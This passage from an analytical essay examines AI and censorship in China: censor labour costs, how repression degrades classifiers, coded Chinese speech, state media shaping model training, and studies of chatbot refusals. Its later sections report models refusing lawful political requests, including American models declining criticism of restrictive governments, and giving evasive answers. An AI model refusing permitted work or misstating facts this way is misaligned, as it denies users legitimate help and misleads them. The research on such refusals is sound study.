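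These two figures do not show that costs rose by 16 percent, because one is an outside estimate of spending that the government does not disclose and the other is a budget category that may cover different things. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* points out that the 2025 budget report has no detailed national breakdown by category, so the official documents do not help much. Law considers it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the overall cost, and these figures do not suggest that it has.

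Savings on censors would be too small to notice in totals of this size. If China had 50,000 censors, each earning 6,000 yuan a month, their wages would come to 3.6 billion yuan a year, or about 0.2 percent of the public security budget. Even if companies dismissed all of them, the budget might not change at all, because under delegated censorship the companies pay most of these wages.

Any saving goes mainly to platforms. Officials would benefit if they responded by demanding more, such as faster deletion or checks on channels that had been too expensive to monitor. Total spending could then stay the same or rise even as the cost of judging each post fell. The best evidence would be a platform's records of how many posts it screened and how many reviewers it employed before and after it adopted a model.

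### Was labour ever the limit?

Some writers expect language models to transform censorship because they assume that governments always wanted to read everything but lacked the staff. Zhu and colleagues calculated that reading every Weibo post in 2012 would have taken 1,400 people at any moment, or 4,200 across three shifts, assuming 70,000 posts a minute and workers who could each read 50 a minute. They concluded that Weibo must rely heavily on automation. The Reuters interviews support this, since the 150 censors handled about 3 million posts a day, or 3 percent of the total.

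The shortage of readers seems to have mattered. In one test, Zhu and colleagues submitted a post containing "falun", part of the name of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Weibo told them that a technical delay would last a minute or two, but the post took more than five hours to appear, presumably because it was waiting for a human reviewer. Censors also took much longer over some subjects than others. They began deleting heavily within about three hours of the first posts about deadly rainstorms in Beijing, but took 33 hours for posts about abuses of the one-child policy and 22 days for posts about factories in Dalian that processed corpses. They may not have noticed the last two subjects at first, or may not have been told to treat them as important.

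CPJ's source remembered a clearer case of overload after a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou in July 2011, when so many ordinary users joined the discussion that the censors briefly did not know what to do. Weibo responded by hiring faster. At such moments, a model that could read every new post would have given the company reviewing capacity that it could not quickly get by hiring people.

At the wages Reuters reported, 4,200 censors would have cost about $25 million a year, which is a lot for one company to spend on deleting posts but very little for a government that spends more than a trillion yuan on public security. The state could have required platforms to employ that many people, or paid for them itself. It didn't, which suggests that officials thought a smaller staff was good enough.

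Weibo's censors had ways to avoid reading most posts. They put outspoken users into special groups and had staff read everything those users wrote, while most other people's posts got only an automatic check. When censors found a forbidden post, they could delete its reposts at the same time. Zhu and colleagues found that more than 82 percent of reposted items disappeared in clusters only minutes apart. Staff could also search for a word and remove old posts in bulk. At about 3:25 one morning in July 2012, 44 posts containing "37 people", the reported death toll from the Beijing storms, vanished within five minutes. They came from different users, and some were five days old.

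Fear further reduced how much censors had to read, because people wrote less. In September 2013, China's highest court and prosecutor announced that people could face up to three years in prison for defamation if a false rumour they posted drew 5,000 views or 500 reposts. CPJ's source recalled that original posting on Weibo fell rapidly, and that users, most of whom never met a censor, became reluctant to share even what they saw in their daily lives. The source considered the lack of clear rules the core of the system, because people who could not tell what was forbidden learned to keep quiet.

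More censors would not have prevented every mistake. Nikolai Chernyshevsky wrote *What Is to Be Done?*, a novel that inspired generations of Russian revolutionaries, in a Tsarist prison. A prison censor and a publication censor approved it before it appeared in 1863. They had enough time to read the book but failed to see what it would mean to its readers. A model might have flagged the novel, but only if someone had instructed it to look for more than open attacks on the Tsar.

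The need for human readers therefore limited how many posts got individual attention, how soon they got it and how far censors could reach beyond the large public platforms. It did not stop the Chinese government from controlling most public discussion, because fear and friction work without anyone reading every post. Cheap reading by models is therefore unlikely to produce a sudden jump in political control in China. The larger change may come on small forums, in voice messages and in private group chats, where keyword lists were crude and human review was rarely worth the wages.

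For a government with weak platforms and few trained censors, labour may have been a more serious obstacle. To copy Weibo's office in Tianjin, it would have had to recruit and train people and keep them in a dull job that, according to the former censors, many soon left. A model removes much of that work, but the government would still need access to what people write and some means of acting on the results, which renting a cheap model does not provide.

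## Why repression makes automated censorship less accurate

A language model saves a censor money only if it makes few mistakes, and there is reason to expect more mistakes in the countries that censor most. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression deprives a filter of the examples it would learn from, which he calls the authoritarian data problem. The problem applies most clearly to classifiers that companies train on posts from their own platforms. Instruction-following models avoid much of it because they are trained on text from all over the world, but some of that text comes from censored websites and state newspapers and affects what the models write.

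### From silence to a weak filter

People who fear punishment keep quiet, soften what they write or use coded language. Their platforms therefore hold few examples of open dissent, and a classifier trained on those platforms learns little about what dissent looks like. In a crisis, such as a wave of protests, many people stop being careful and write things unlike anything in the training data. The classifier then makes the most mistakes when the government most needs it to work.

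Self-censorship reduces the accuracy of automated censorship more than deletion does, because a company keeps deleted posts in its records and can still use them as training examples, but it has no record of posts that people decided not to write.

Suppose a company labels n posts at random, and a particular way of criticising the leader makes up a share s of everything people write. Then

chance that the labelled posts include at least one example = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

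If one post in 50,000 uses the phrasing and the company labels 100,000 posts, the chance that at least one of them contains it is about 86 percent. If fear cuts its use by nine-tenths, to one post in 500,000, the chance falls to 18 percent. The company could get back to 86 percent by labelling a million posts, but if people have stopped using the phrasing altogether, no number of posts will help. These figures are invented, and a real classifier would do better because it can recognise phrasings that resemble its examples, but they show why more data from the same platform may be of little use.

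### Yang's experiment

Farrell describes how Yang tested the argument in a 2023 draft. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company that the draft does not name. The experiment therefore used something close to the software Chinese censors rely on.

According to the draft's abstract, the filter became less accurate as censorship and repression increased, and the drop was larger in crises. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted that abstract in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), and the abstract of the 2025 version repeats both findings. Yang's summaries don't give the size of the drop, so its practical importance is hard to judge. A censor would barely notice a fall from 95 to 93 percent accuracy but could not ignore a fall to 60 percent.

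A classifier will make more mistakes if people's language changes during a crisis, whether or not the new language is more sincere. The 2023 abstract describes crises as times when people reveal their true preferences, but that is hard to establish, since people in an angry crowd may also exaggerate or repeat slogans they only half believe.

Yang also tried two remedies. Adding more data from censored platforms, even a great deal, improved accuracy only negligibly. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly, presumably because people there still used phrasings that had disappeared from Weibo. Free speech abroad can therefore make domestic censorship more accurate. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts 2023) describes this as half of a two-way flow, in which censored text also influences AI developed in democracies.

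Law expects imported data to help less, because political discussion on Western platforms often differs in style from discussion inside China, and foreign workers hired to write or label examples may not understand the slang. Law also cites simulations in which the added data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data. Yang's result is compatible with this, because extra data can improve a filter considerably and still leave it worse than one built without repression.

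Law advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that they don't give censors examples of coded language. This might protect codes that people inside China still use. But plain criticism also helps censors, because it gives their filters examples of what people on Weibo might write if they stopped being afraid.

### Models trained on worldwide text

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that language models could learn to identify a type of text accurately from only a few examples, and listed identifying political dissent as one possible use. A company with an instruction-following model may not need any examples. It can describe what it wants removed, and the model can draw on what it learned from foreign news, Chinese-language writing from outside the mainland and accounts of protests in other countries. The company gets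 much the same benefit that Yang got from the Twitter posts, without having to collect any.

A filter can therefore recognize dissent even when local examples are scarce. This weakens Yang's argument considerably, though the exact extent is unclear because the experiment used a company's own classifier. Researchers could give a classifier and an instructed model the same posts from before and during a crisis. If the argument extends to instructed models, their accuracy should fall about as much as the classifier's.

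People still hide their views, and may hide them more carefully if they believe software reads everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that governments benefit when people overestimate what AI can do, because people then censor themselves even where the state cannot monitor them.

A company also needs local examples to test its model. To find out whether the model catches 95 percent of calls to protest, the company has to collect such calls and count how many the model misses. If people have written few of them recently, the company has to use old posts or make some up, and may not discover a weakness until a crisis.

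Official records may not be a reliable check either. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials may suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. A model could match these records perfectly and still be wrong about what people wrote.

Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They concluded that the system is best at profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. A wrong decision about one post matters less for profiling than for deletion, because a profile can draw on many posts by the same person.

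### Puns and sound-alikes

Chinese offers many ways to disguise a word because many characters sound alike. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 posts from RedNote, a Chinese social media app, in which users had replaced words with similar-sounding characters, letters or numbers. Half the posts were offensive. One appeared to say that a building was sheltered from the wind, but sounded like the Chinese for "this idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified it as an ordinary description.

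GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. Asking it to reason step by step raised the number missed to 157, because it considered only the literal meaning. Giving it each post in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters, along with the original characters reduced the number to 125. A censor could also add pinyin at almost no cost.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested models on 7,744 Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contained coded language. The title quotes a real example. The Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat", so a customer could write "newspaper eat" to complain about a restaurant without its owner noticing.

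| Test | Model | Share of target posts caught | Share of flagged posts that were targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 44% | 95% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o with pinyin | 50% | 93% |
| Guo and colleagues | o3-mini | 54% | 88% |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| Wan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Wan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% | 67% |

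The two tests set different tasks, so the higher catch rates in the second do not show that the newer models are better. Guo and colleagues asked models whether a disguised post was offensive. Wan and colleagues gave models a definition and examples, then asked whether a review contained a code at all. Neither test involved political speech, and stronger models released since then would probably do better at both tasks.

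A company that pays fines only for what it leaves up might be happy with a model that catches 92 percent, even if a third of its flags are wrong. But flagging every code would also remove many jokes. The harmless posts in Guo and colleagues' collection used the same kinds of substitution, mostly in play or by accident. To leave those up, the model has to work out what the code means, which is harder. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to name the type of code in each review, fewer than half of its answers were correct for the most common type, in which the disguised phrase is also an ordinary phrase.

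Codes are also likely to protect a small group of friends for longer than a mass movement. A call to protest has to reach a lot of people, and a pun that thousands of people understand has probably been explained somewhere an employee can find it. Wan and colleagues began their collection with 23 reviews that people had shared on social media or journalists had reported. The 900 coded reviews contained only 184 different coded expressions, partly because the researchers searched for expressions they had already found.

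### When meanings change overnight

Law writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". This is closer to the truth for a trained classifier than for a model following instructions. An instruction to remove anything that encourages people to gather would cover a slogan nobody had used before, if its wording made the purpose clear. It would not have covered the blank sheets of paper from the Covid protests, which took their meaning entirely from events.

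The official line can change just as suddenly. For nearly three years the Chinese government described its Covid controls as a "people's war" against the virus. On 7 December 2022 it announced a sweeping relaxation, and senior officials began to stress that the latest variant had weakened. A filter still removing claims that Covid had become mild would have deleted what officials were now telling people.

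Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which the authorities tighten control around a sensitive moment and then abruptly loosen it. In this case the authorities loosened only some controls, while they detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. The right instruction for a censor in mid-December might have been to allow expressions of relief that lockdowns were over but remove any suggestion that protests had ended them. An instructed model could have started applying that rule the same day, but first an employee would have had to work out the new line while officials were still revising it.

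Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot solve the problem of adaptation, because models learn from past behaviour and people change their behaviour once they know what the state is looking for. The argument is strongest for systems that try to predict which citizens will become dissidents. It applies less to models that screen posts against a written rule, since these depend less on past behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can filter content with predictable cues.

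Law hopes that new slogans and a shortage of human reviewers could together let sensitive information spread during unrest. With instructed models, this is most likely in the first hours or days of a protest, before the censors understand it.

### Languages with little outside text

Yang's argument holds better for languages in which models have little text from freer countries to learn from. Ryan and colleagues report that large commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, perform poorly in the country's minority languages. Companies have little commercial reason to improve that performance. China's 1.4 billion people include about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongols, and 1.7 million ethnic Koreans. Some do not speak or read their group's language, but millions of people post in languages that filters built on Chinese-language models cannot screen.

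Speakers abroad can fill only part of the gap. Just over a million Uyghur speakers, for example, live in Central Asia and Turkey. A model that learns Uyghur from the web also learns a good deal of it from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that these outlets supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data.

Korean is different because South Korea produces an enormous amount of text outside Chinese control. If a Chinese model handles Korean badly, its developer has probably neglected the language, and a censor could switch to another model. A censor working in Uyghur or Tibetan could not easily do the same.

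The Chinese state is funding work to close the gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. It plans to use them in a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", which would identify topics, track trends and analyse sentiment. The laboratory also arranged for six regional universities to share language data. In June 2025 the authorities in Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan-language models, citing the city's "long-term stability".

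These announcements show what the state wants to build, but not how well any of it works. Universities can collect textbooks, broadcasts and official translations fairly easily. Those sources contain few examples of what angry Tibetans write to one another, so the new models may handle official language well but struggle to recognize dissent.

Uyghurs cannot speak freely even when the filter is weak. Ryan and colleagues note that the authorities in Xinjiang have forced residents to install surveillance apps and used mass data collection to flag suspicious behaviour. People who expect the police to inspect their phones have good reason to keep quiet, and their silence makes a Uyghur-language model still harder to train.

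### How censored text changes a model

Censorship and propaganda also change the text that models everywhere learn from. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings made from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows Chinese censorship rules, with embeddings made from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored and which China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a set of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers.

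The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history. If an encyclopedia often mentions elections alongside chaos, for instance, the numbers for the two words will move closer together, and software that uses those numbers to rate headlines may treat news of an election as bad news.

Developers who need a lot of Chinese text will find more censored text than uncensored text. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) reports that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so most Chinese writing on any subject comes from there.

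Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, looked for the effects in seven American models. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones, so a model has probably learned Simplified Chinese from more heavily censored text. The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including banned keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 random nouns as a control. They made each request in both scripts and repeated it ten times.

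When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their festivals and music and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide. Its answers on the sensitive subjects tended to be more opinionated in Traditional characters.

The researchers also trained a classifier on articles from the two encyclopedias to distinguish censored from uncensored text. It correctly classified 91 percent of a separate set of news articles, and for four of the seven models it labelled significantly more of the Simplified answers as censored. The classifier is a small example of how text from freer places can help a censor, because it learned what censored writing looks like by comparing it with an encyclopedia that China blocks. But it recognises the style of a source, which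 is very different from identifying forbidden posts.

Ahmed and colleagues report censorship bias in every model they tested, counting any of four signs as evidence. One sign, a significant difference in refusals between scripts, is doubtful because they counted it whichever script had more refusals. Overall, the models refused more often in Traditional Chinese (9,835 times) than in Simplified Chinese (7,850). Refusals may also come from safety training added later. With refusals left out, every model still showed at least one of the other three signs when asked in Chinese, but only GPT-4o showed all three, so the bias seems real but uneven.

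### State media in the training data

A government can shape what a model learns by publishing large amounts of its own text, as well as by deleting text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies of how such publishing affects models. The first step was to search CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The search found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24 percent.

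The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of these phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. This suggests that the developers trained these models on state media too, although they don't publish their training data.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model, further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect. The change also appeared in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

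Commercial models showed the pattern this experiment would predict. Nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions without being told the language of each prompt. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models also gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language.

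The Llama experiment is the best evidence of cause and effect, but it trained a fairly small, old model on a high concentration of state media, which in ordinary training is mixed with a great deal of other text. The comparisons between languages cannot rule out other explanations. For example, people in China might write more favourably about their government out of sincere national pride. Together, the studies still make it likely that state media accounts for some of the difference.

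Repetition helps to explain how so much state text gets into training data. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same wording moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general background. Removing the official outlets from the training data would therefore leave many copies of their text. Unlike readers of a state newspaper, a chatbot's users also can't tell that an answer began as a government statement.

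The influence can continue after training, because many chatbots search for documents to use in their answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that searching state media aimed at foreign readers made a system's answers differ more between languages. A government can therefore influence a foreign company's chatbot without any power over the company.

The consequences for screening posts are harder to predict. A model that learned mostly from official accounts of an event might miss an indirect reference to something those accounts leave out. It might also be better at noticing when a post departs from the official version. Waight and colleagues measured how models answer questions, not how they label other people's posts. Researchers could test this by having a model screen the same critical posts under the same written rule before and after extra training on state media.

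## Which political requests censored chatbots refuse

A chatbot trained partly on state media can still give answers that no Chinese newspaper could print. China therefore regulates what chatbots may answer, and companies comply largely by making them refuse. Chatbots are well suited to testing theories of censorship because researchers can send them hundreds of nearly identical requests, changing one feature at a time. Chinese models refuse requests for help with political organising more often than requests for criticism, as those theories predict, but when the subject is China they also refuse most requests for criticism.

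### What the rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Providers must also register their algorithms, train on lawful data, and prevent illegal output by screening content and retraining the model.

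These prohibitions are as broad as those in the Cybersecurity Law, but a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, attaches numbers to them. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, dates its release to April 2025 and its entry into force to that November. Its drafters built on a technical document from February 2024, as CSET notes, so companies had probably been preparing for it. Ryan and colleagues describe the main requirements:

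| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Exclude any source with more than 5% illegal or undesirable information |
| Samples of training data | Check at least 4,000 items by hand from each collection; at least 96% must be acceptable |
| Test questions | Keep at least 2,000, covering 31 categories of risk |
| Answers | At least 90% acceptable in a random test of 1,000 questions |
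| Questions the model should refuse | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuse fewer than 5% |

Unlike the Cybersecurity Law, the standard limits wrongful refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail its test. But the limit applies to neutral questions, such as those about culture or history, and does little to protect criticism.

In 2024 a laboratory at Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute released thousands of test questions for the 31 categories. Ryan and colleagues found that the collection classes both a question about how citizens can legally criticise policy and a question about planning a peaceful demonstration as violations of "core socialist values". The censors King and colleagues studied treated criticism and organising very differently, but a company training its chatbot to pass this test has little reason to distinguish them.

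Regulators also check on companies directly. From April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data, and that two other firms had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. Chinese engineers compared the work to Whac-a-Mole, because staff try to think of each euphemism before users do. Baidu's Ernie Bot ended one conversation when a user asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, an allusion to Winnie-the-Pooh, a character used to mock Xi Jinping.

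### Restrictions in the model and around it

A provider can combine trained refusals with live filters to reach the 95 percent target. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for these filters in five chatbot services, from Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance (Doubao), Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). In March 2025 they asked each service 80 sensitive questions, five times each, in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the traffic to their browser, which revealed text that the services had sent but not displayed.

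The researchers found that a service could step in at three points:

1. when the question arrives, before the model does anything with it;
2. during or after a web search, before the answer begins;
3. while the answer is appearing on the screen, or once it is complete.

Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao only 14.

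Filters on questions worked consistently. If DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question on arrival, it did so all five times the question was asked. All four blocked a question in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Filters on answers were erratic, presumably because a model words its answer differently each time. In 349 cases, a service cut off its answer to a particular question at least once, but it did so in every run in only 29 of them. When asked who leads China, Qwen named Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

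Web searches may make such cut-offs more likely. DeepSeek answered 88 percent of questions when it skipped the search, but 22 percent when it completed one. The searches may have added forbidden details from foreign news pages to the answers, although DeepSeek may also have searched more often when the subject was sensitive.

Refusals that came from the model's training were unreliable too. Questions that produced such a refusal at least once did so in about three out of five runs on average. When asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his job, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one run, but mentioned reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. A company that has to refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions can't depend on training this uneven, so it has good reason to add filters.

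Ryan and colleagues tested how much of a model's refusal comes from training alone by running models on other companies' servers, where the original provider's filters do not apply. They showed six models 200 images, most of them on twelve sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, and asked them to describe each image and explain its likely meaning. On Alibaba's international service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the requests about sensitive images. On an American company's servers, the same model answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. Nearly all the remaining refusals were explicit replies from the model rather than error messages, so some of the restrictions are probably in its weights. GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, answered almost everything on American servers but returned nothing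 for any image of Party leaders or Uyghur protests on a service based in Singapore.

The researchers also included harmless images for comparison. One group of requests was mainly about foreign protests, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. Qwen failed to answer 15 percent of these requests on Alibaba's service but answered all of them on American servers. Alibaba's filter therefore seems to react to protests even when they have no connection with China.

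Models that answered were not always candid. Ernie and DeepSeek responded to nearly every image, but the Chinese models tended to describe pictures of the Tiananmen protests without words such as "crackdown". When the researchers showed Ernie a photo of a Falun Gong protest in London and asked about it in English, it mentioned the group's persecution. When they asked in Simplified Chinese, it warned the user to resist the infiltration of cults.

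### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to most of the models in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent, and ChatGLM, another Chinese model, 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

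The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in their error rates. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as the arrest of the journalist Gao Yu. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 8 percent of Baichuan's and ChatGLM's and 6 to 10 percent of the American models'. Frequent refusals may keep the error rate down, since a refusal contains no factual mistakes. Some errors also looked like evasion. For example, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, as a democracy activist.

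A general reluctance to answer, which might come from weaker technology or different customers, cannot fully explain why Chinese models refuse more than American ones. Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions on less sensitive topics, which Chinese websites discuss openly, and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If censored training text were the main cause, switching to English should have closed more of the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules matter, although ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

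Most of these questions ask for facts about people and events. They help identify sensitive subjects and sometimes reveal odd refusals. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. But factual questions can't show whether a chatbot would treat a critic differently from an organiser.

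### Changing one feature of a request

Liu and colleagues designed an experiment to test that difference. They wrote 216 political requests of about 55 words each, on 18 topics such as the minimum wage and election procedures. In every request a private citizen wants help with something lawful and peaceful. The researchers varied three features:

- **Place:** two cities in China, two in a foreign democracy, or two fictional towns.
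- **Organising:** recruiting other people for something like a petition, strike or public meeting, or researching and writing something alone.
- **Attitude:** supporting the government's policy or opposing it.

The researchers changed the place by replacing only the city names and the word for the government, so a request about election procedures in Beijing and Shanghai was otherwise identical to one about Washington and Atlanta. They sent the requests in English to four Chinese models, four American models, and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

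| Share of requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 28% |
| American models | 23% | 0% | under 1% |
| Open-weight models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

The location named in the request made the largest difference. Kimi, for example, gave practical advice on organising a petition in Canada, but for Chinese cities it refused and directed the user to official channels. The results for fictional towns show that the models did not refuse merely because a request mentioned a place.

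The next table shows how organising and attitude affected the Chinese models, averaged over all the places.

| Share of requests refused by Chinese models | Supports the policy | Opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 24% | 42% |
| Organising others | 54% | 66% |

On average, organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. As King and colleagues' theory implies, organising mattered even when it favoured the government. The models refused to help people organise in support of a policy more often than they refused to help someone acting alone criticise it. But the theory does not explain why they refused 42 percent of the requests for criticism, since these involved no organising.

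The Chinese models refused requests for criticism even more often when the criticism concerned China. They received 288 requests about China, 72 of each of the four kinds in the table, and granted only 40. Across all the places, they refused 51 requests to write alone in support of a policy, so they must have granted at least 21 of the 72 such requests about China. That leaves at most 19 granted requests to write alone against a Chinese policy, which means they refused at least 53 of 72, or 74 percent. Chinese censors in 2013 left most complaints about policy online, so the chatbots are much stricter than the censors were.

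By the same totals, the models refused at least 32 of the 72 requests to write as an individual in support of a Chinese policy. A censor who was worried about organising or wanted to silence opponents would not object to those requests. Many of these refusals look like attempts to avoid Chinese politics altogether.

The average also conceals large differences between the four models.

| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Effect of organising, in points |
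|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Kimi | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| Qwen | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |

DeepSeek did not refuse organising requests more often than other requests, which contradicts the theory. Doubao refused most often here, although its service had blocked the fewest questions in Ablove and colleagues' test. This may be because ByteDance relies more on training than on filters, or because Doubao discusses politics but refuses to help people take part in it.

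Doubao also refused a task that a censor might need. When the researchers asked the Chinese models only to label each request by how much it involved organising, Doubao refused in 61 of the 72 cases where the request concerned political organising in China. The other three models labelled every request. A platform could not use Doubao to find calls to protest without changing it, so restrictions meant for a chatbot's users can also hinder the screening of posts.

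### How far these results can be trusted

The experiment included requests to organise something non-political, such as a book drive for a library. For these, organising raised refusals by only 8 points, which suggests that it leads to refusals mainly when it is political. But this comparison is based on 12 requests and four models. The difference was significant when the researchers allowed for variation between topics (p = 0.037), but not when they allowed for variation between models (p = 0.26).

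The effect of place was much weaker in Chinese, and results in Chinese matter more for censorship inside China. The gap in refusals between China and a foreign democracy was 62 points in English but 18 in Chinese. Organising had about the same effect in both languages. Part of the difference arose because a count of explicit refusals misses evasive or heavily qualified answers, which made up about 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting these answers as unhelpful widened the gap in Chinese to 32 points, still about half the gap in English.

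Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models as a group are especially reluctant about politics, by comparing harmful political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 89 percent of the political requests and the American models refused 65 percent, a gap of 24 points. The gap for the other requests was 6 points, which is 18 points smaller, so the Chinese models seemed more cautious about politics in particular.

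With eight models, such a difference could easily arise by chance. There are 70 ways to divide the models into two groups of four, and 17 of them produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, removed the difference. Both groups also refused nearly all the non-political requests, which left little room for a gap there. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how particular Chinese models sort requests than about a general difference between the two countries' models. A model with a high refusal rate may also still comply when a request is reworded.

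### American models and other governments

The American models' refusals fit the theory that censorship targets organising surprisingly well. The published rates imply that these models refused 67 of 864 political requests, and that 66 of those 67 concerned China and 65 involved organising. They refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise against a Chinese policy and just under a quarter of the requests to organise in support of one. They hardly ever refused to help someone criticise China without organising. Apart from the effect of the request's attitude to the policy, this pattern is closer to what King and colleagues found among human censors than the Chinese models' pattern is.

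No Chinese law requires an American company to refuse these requests. Its model may refuse them out of caution, because a person who organises a strike in Wuhan could go to prison. Refusals that resemble censorship can therefore have another cause, and the same caution may explain some of the Chinese models' refusals.

American models are also more cautious about several other governments, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026 the Board asked ten commercial models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, to criticise the leaders and institutions of ten countries and territories. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish such criticism, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. The Board sent every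 request in English from Australia, where the criticism would be legal.

The models refused 34 percent of requests for a critical protest flyer or satirical poem about the restrictive countries, and 14 percent for the permissive ones. Developers differed widely. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent for restrictive countries and none for permissive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent for restrictive countries and 16 percent for permissive ones. Most models refused flyers more often than poems, which resembles the distinction between organising and opinion, although flyers and poems also differ in other ways.

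The reasons the models gave are a poor guide to why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, once on the grounds that it could not criticise any political leader in a protest context, but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro told a user in Australia that it could not violate Thailand's law against insulting the king.

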